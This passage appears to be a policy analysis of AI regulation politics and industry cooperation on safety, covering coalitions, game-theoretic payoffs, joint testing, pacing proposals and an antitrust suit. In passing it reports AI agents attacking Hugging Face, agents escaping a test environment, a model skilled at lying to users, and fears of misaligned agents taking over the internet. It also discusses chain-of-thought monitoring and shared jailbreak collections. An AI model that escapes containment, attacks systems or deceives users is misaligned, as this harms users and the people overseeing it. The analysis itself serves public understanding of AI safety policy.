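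Those two groups left because of who was paying, not because of the priorities. Partners in an incompletely theorised agreement can keep their reasons to themselves, but they need to know who the other partners are. If every invitation had named OpenAI as the funder, it might have had fewer allies at first, but it would have been less likely to lose them in public.

### Why blocking takes a looser alliance

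A federal bill normally has to get through a committee, win time on the House floor, pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and be signed by the president. If it had an independent 70% chance at each of these five stages, it would become law only 17% of the time. In practice the stages are correlated, since a popular bill tends to do well at all of them, but opponents can still block a bill by defeating it at any one stage.

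Committees can stop a bill without voting against it. Obernolte and Trahan divided the June draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science Committee approved 11 bills on research, education and similar subjects in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee, and Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November.

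People who want to pass a law have to agree on its text, and each new draft may drive away a partner. Bannon, the Teamsters and the rest of the alliance against the moratorium only had to agree to delete a clause, which left each state free to decide what a good AI law would contain. When Trahan offered the alliance's members a specific alternative, their responses began to differ.

Those who want to keep existing law have the advantage, whatever their politics. Meta, Fei-Fei Li and Nancy Pelosi had no common programme for AI, but they needed only Newsom's veto to stop SB 1047, and California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than 40 years. The White House needed even less than a veto to help stop Fiefia's bill in Utah. The light-touch network has often won when it only had to block a new rule, but preemption is harder for it because it has to get a law passed.

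Supporters of federal safety rules will face the same problem in January 2027. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so even if they all agree, they will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Those senators may want the preemption that many Democrats promised to resist. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

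The companies may now have more to lose from a stalemate than they did in 2025. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and that many winners had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance. If those states pass strict and differing laws, companies that once rejected a federal floor may see a strong one as their best chance of persuading states to stop passing them.

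## Cooperation among rival AI companies

Frontier companies compete for customers, engineers and chips, and some of their leaders fund opposing sides in elections. Yet they have cooperated on safety since 2023, and in September 2026 the heads of four of them said publicly that the field should slow down. A company gives up little by sharing information about a dangerous flaw, but it could lose its lead if it agrees to build more slowly.

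### What the companies exchange

| Kind of cooperation | What companies exchange | What they withhold | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research | Ideas, methods and results | Most details of how they train models | Other researchers, after publication |
| Frontier Model Forum | Information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Trade secrets, and anything else a member prefers to keep | The members themselves |
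| Tests of one another's models | Access to models on sale, and test results | Unreleased models | The rival that runs the tests |
| Access for outside evaluators | A view of training and safety practices | Some intellectual property | The evaluators, who may have to accept redactions |
| Joint requests to governments | A common position | Their own commercial plans | Officials, if they ask for evidence |

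Joint research is the least sensitive of these. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, led a 2025 paper called *Chain of Thought Monitorability* with co-authors at several competing companies. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can sometimes catch a model planning to misbehave. The paper urged developers to preserve this way of monitoring models, but they don't have to follow that advice. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes recurrent depth, a technique in which a model processes a question repeatedly before answering. It can make models more capable but harder to monitor, so a company that avoids it for safety reasons may fall behind one that uses it.

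Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit, in July 2023. By March 2025, every member had signed an agreement to share safety information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members tell each other about jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and poisoned training data, among other things (*FMF Information Sharing*). The forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks and used the shared information to write guidance on prompts that could help either a scientist or an attacker.

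Sharing is voluntary and confidential, so a company can withhold an embarrassing flaw without outsiders finding out. Regulators also learn nothing from it. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) treated information-sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate tools, and warned that confusing them may produce a mechanism that is too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight.

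Some of this cooperation protects profits. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also use the Forum to share information about rivals that copy their models by training on the outputs. Such copying lets Chinese developers offer similar systems at much lower prices. Copies may also lack the original's safeguards, which is a safety argument for stopping them, but the companies would want to protect their business even without that argument.

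In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's released models and published the weaknesses they found. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found some OpenAI models more willing than its own to help with harmful requests. As rivals, the companies had reason to look hard for faults that the other might have missed or played down.

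The two companies later discussed making such tests a legal obligation. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks on 21 September 2026. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models and would have promised to keep none of the data. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* reported that a person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had reached the deal before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and that both companies declined to comment.

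The draft testing pact between OpenAI and Anthropic excluded unreleased models, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. An unreleased model carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so the pact would not have let Anthropic test it. Elon Musk proposed that competitors test each other's models before release, which would cover such models. But a company would then have to show its next product to a rival, and the rival could gain by reporting a problem that delayed it.

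Outside evaluators have no competing product to sell. Anthropic announced in October that six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had received access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Mowshowitz thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. Companies can also withdraw access that no law requires. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, a first for a major model.

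The companies' joint statements to governments commit them to even less. The accord that six of them signed at the White House in September lets each choose its auditor and tests (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop common standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

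### Why both companies race

None of these arrangements makes a company build more slowly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Higher numbers are better and cover everything a company cares about, including profit and safety.

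| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 3 each | Company 0, rival 4 |
| **Company races** | Company 4, rival 0 | 2 each |

The company does better by racing, whatever the rival does. If the rival slows, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. A promise to slow doesn't help, because each still gains by breaking it.

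A penalty can make a mutual slowdown stable. Suppose a regulator fines companies that race but catches only some of them. The expected penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by the fine, so a 25% chance of a fine of 4 gives an expected penalty of 1. Racing while the rival slows down then yields 4 − 1 = 3, the same as slowing down, so neither company gains by breaking a mutual slowdown. The slowdown is also stable under any larger expected penalty.

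But two companies that are already racing may continue. With an expected penalty of 1.5, each gets 0.5 while both race and would get 0 by slowing alone. Slowing is the best choice whatever the rival does only if the penalty exceeds 2, because racing against a racing rival then yields less than 0. If the penalty is between 1 and 2, a company's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to slow. It does better by slowing if it puts that probability above 2 minus the penalty, which is 50% for a penalty of 1.5.

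Now remove the penalty and suppose that racing alone pays only 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because the company fears an accident or expects customers to leave. It would rather slow if its rival slows, since 3 is more than 2.5, but would still rather race if its rival races. Let *q* be the probability it gives to the rival slowing:

- Slowing pays 3*q* on average.
- Racing pays 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 0.5*q*.

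Slowing and racing have the same expected payoff, 2.4, when *q* is 0.8, so a company slows only if it is at least 80% confident that its rival will. At 70%, it expects 2.1 from slowing and 2.35 from racing, so it races even though it believes the rival will probably slow. In this version of the game, outside evaluators could be enough without any fine if they gave each company good evidence of what the other was doing.

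AI companies each have several rivals. If a slowdown fails when even one rival keeps racing, a company with four rivals that decide independently must be about 95% confident that each will slow down to be 80% confident that all four will.

The model also leaves out other countries. The United States cannot directly fine a developer in China, and neither government welcomed Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development. The two governments have since taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

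The payoffs also depend on both companies fearing the same danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia calls warnings of existential risk unscientific, though he thinks a lab that cannot contain its experiments should shut down (Fladgate). An executive who shares Zuckerberg's view might value mutual slowing at 1.5 and mutual racing at 2, and would then have no reason to want a pact, even a fully verifiable one.

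### The testing body that industry would pay for

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body, modelled on the brokers' regulator FINRA, that would examine frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary, as Constantin reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). Industry would provide most of the money because the tests would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

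Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing such a body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They first wanted the federal government to oversee it. Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that they decided to go ahead without that oversight when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. They hoped to launch the authority by early 2027. It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still unclear.

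The planned body's voluntary membership is a large departure from FINRA. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency approves its rules. An AI company could leave the planned body if it were punished. The body could still give members better information about each other, which would help if companies see little appeal in racing alone. It could do much less to restrain a company that expects to gain a great deal by racing.

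Hassabis told a conference in Dublin that autumn that certification should be proportionate to the risks and adapt quickly to the technology. At the same event, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the industry needed to get over its "allergy" to regulation (The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*). The two aims are in tension, because a private body can revise a test in weeks but lacks a legislature's power to make companies take it.

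### Amodei's two plans and his rivals' replies

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asked the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that a more capable group could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

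Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models behave deceptively and carry out attacks, so he now believes researchers could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a passage in which Amodei wanted companies to begin setting standards voluntarily because legislation takes time. He expected this to work better with evaluators, who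 could verify what each company was doing.

Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support the same day, but they supported different things:

- Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the company would slow down.
- Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.
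- Hassabis backed the call and continued to promote his standards body, which he said must not stifle innovation.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan in their replies. Musk's reservation matters most because keeping a model from the public reduces misuse by customers but does not stop the company from using it to build a better one, which is the process Amodei most wanted to slow.

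In November, Amodei asked Congress to make pacing compulsory. Common Dreams lists the five parts of his plan: risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally; independent tests, with government power to block a model; embedded evaluators; a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor; and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

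The tests and evaluators would raise the chance of catching a company that raced, and the waiting period would give regulators a clear rule to enforce. Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that the checks would constrain companies, since he cannot see how to specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. Regulators would have to offset poor detection with larger fines. In the game, a regulator that caught only one racer in ten would need a fine of 10 to impose an expected penalty of 1. That fine is more than twice what a company gains in total by racing alone.

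### The antitrust suit

Lawsuits are another obstacle to any agreement to slow down. Six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, giving customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

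*Buist v. Anthropic* relies on the companies' public statements, as Stan explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs cite the four leaders' comments on 12 September and the employees' earlier statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or a federal agency for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

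The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the plaintiffs have to prove that the companies agreed on something. Four executives can all favour slowing down without having agreed on how much or for how long. Musk's comment that research would probably not slow makes an agreement look less likely. But if the plaintiffs can prove one, safety may be a poor defence. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1978, when it ruled against a society of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids endangered the public.

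Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and antitrust exemptions, and said this could look like "moat digging" (Fladgate).

Guidance from regulators is a milder alternative to a formal antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. Both have precedents in cybersecurity. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department advised companies that exchanging technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law, and in 2015 Congress added an exemption for such exchanges. Private lawyers have also begun to advise AI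 companies, as in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

Guidance would not have prevented the subscribers' suit, because it only describes what regulators intend to do and does not bind private plaintiffs. Guidance is probably enough to let companies exchange jailbreaks, since doing so improves products without limiting their supply. An agreement on when to train or release models affects competition directly, and companies would be much safer if a law set the timetable. Amodei's November plan avoids most of this problem by seeking a law, since American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for one.

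### Whether any company has slowed at a cost

Anthropic has the best claim to have slowed its own AI development. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January to better protect the new model against theft and improve its alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the delay will grow if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. It now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, although safety work is exempt. That wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wants Congress to impose.

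Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic probably gave up some of its lead and some sales, but outsiders cannot say how much. They do not know how soon the model would otherwise have been ready, and a reputation for caution may have helped the company with recruits and with investors before its planned share sale.

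OpenAI also held back. In late September it paused training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a test environment, according to Fortune. Two days after that report, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved good at lying to users in tests. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. The cancellation must have cost OpenAI some revenue, but selling an unreliable model would have lost it customers and perhaps led to lawsuits, so it was not necessarily giving up an advantage for the common good.

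These cases suggest that a company that slows down alone does better than the game's payoff of 0, at least if it is in the lead and the delay lasts only a few weeks. David Sacks had made the same argument when he told the companies to stop asking for permission. The cases do not show that a company would accept a delay long enough to lose its lead, which is the situation Amodei's argument for legislation depends on.

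### The charge that cooperation protects incumbents

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same argument as Sacks about compliance costs, and adds that strict rules might hurt open-weight models, which may become the closed companies' most serious competitors.

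The magazine also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine links it to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy, which it says funds METR. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties do not show that METR has softened a report, but the Accenture contract fits Charlie Bullock's worry that auditors may be lenient when companies choose and pay them.

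Anthropic's main reply is that its proposed rules would cover only very large developers. But The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company also wants to review the criteria every year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capabilities. These changes make sense if dangerous models become cheaper to train, though they could bring more companies under the rules.

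A waiting period would partly help challengers. If the leading company has to wait 90 days before using its best model to help develop the next one, a competitor that is six months behind can use the time to catch up. But once the competitor reaches the frontier, it has to wait too. The rule would therefore narrow the leader's advantage while making it harder for anyone to overtake quickly. Amodei would accept that drawback to keep humans in control of the process.

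The exemptions for small developers do not address Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. Six companies agreed in the White House accord to develop standards together, and three planned the testing authority. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, fears that government control would not help, because the largest companies can afford the lawyers to influence a regulator too (Freedom Bunker). But a public agency would at least have to explain its rules and defend them in court. Giving smaller companies and independent experts votes on the planned authority's standards could address more of Gomez's complaint than exempting more small firms from them.
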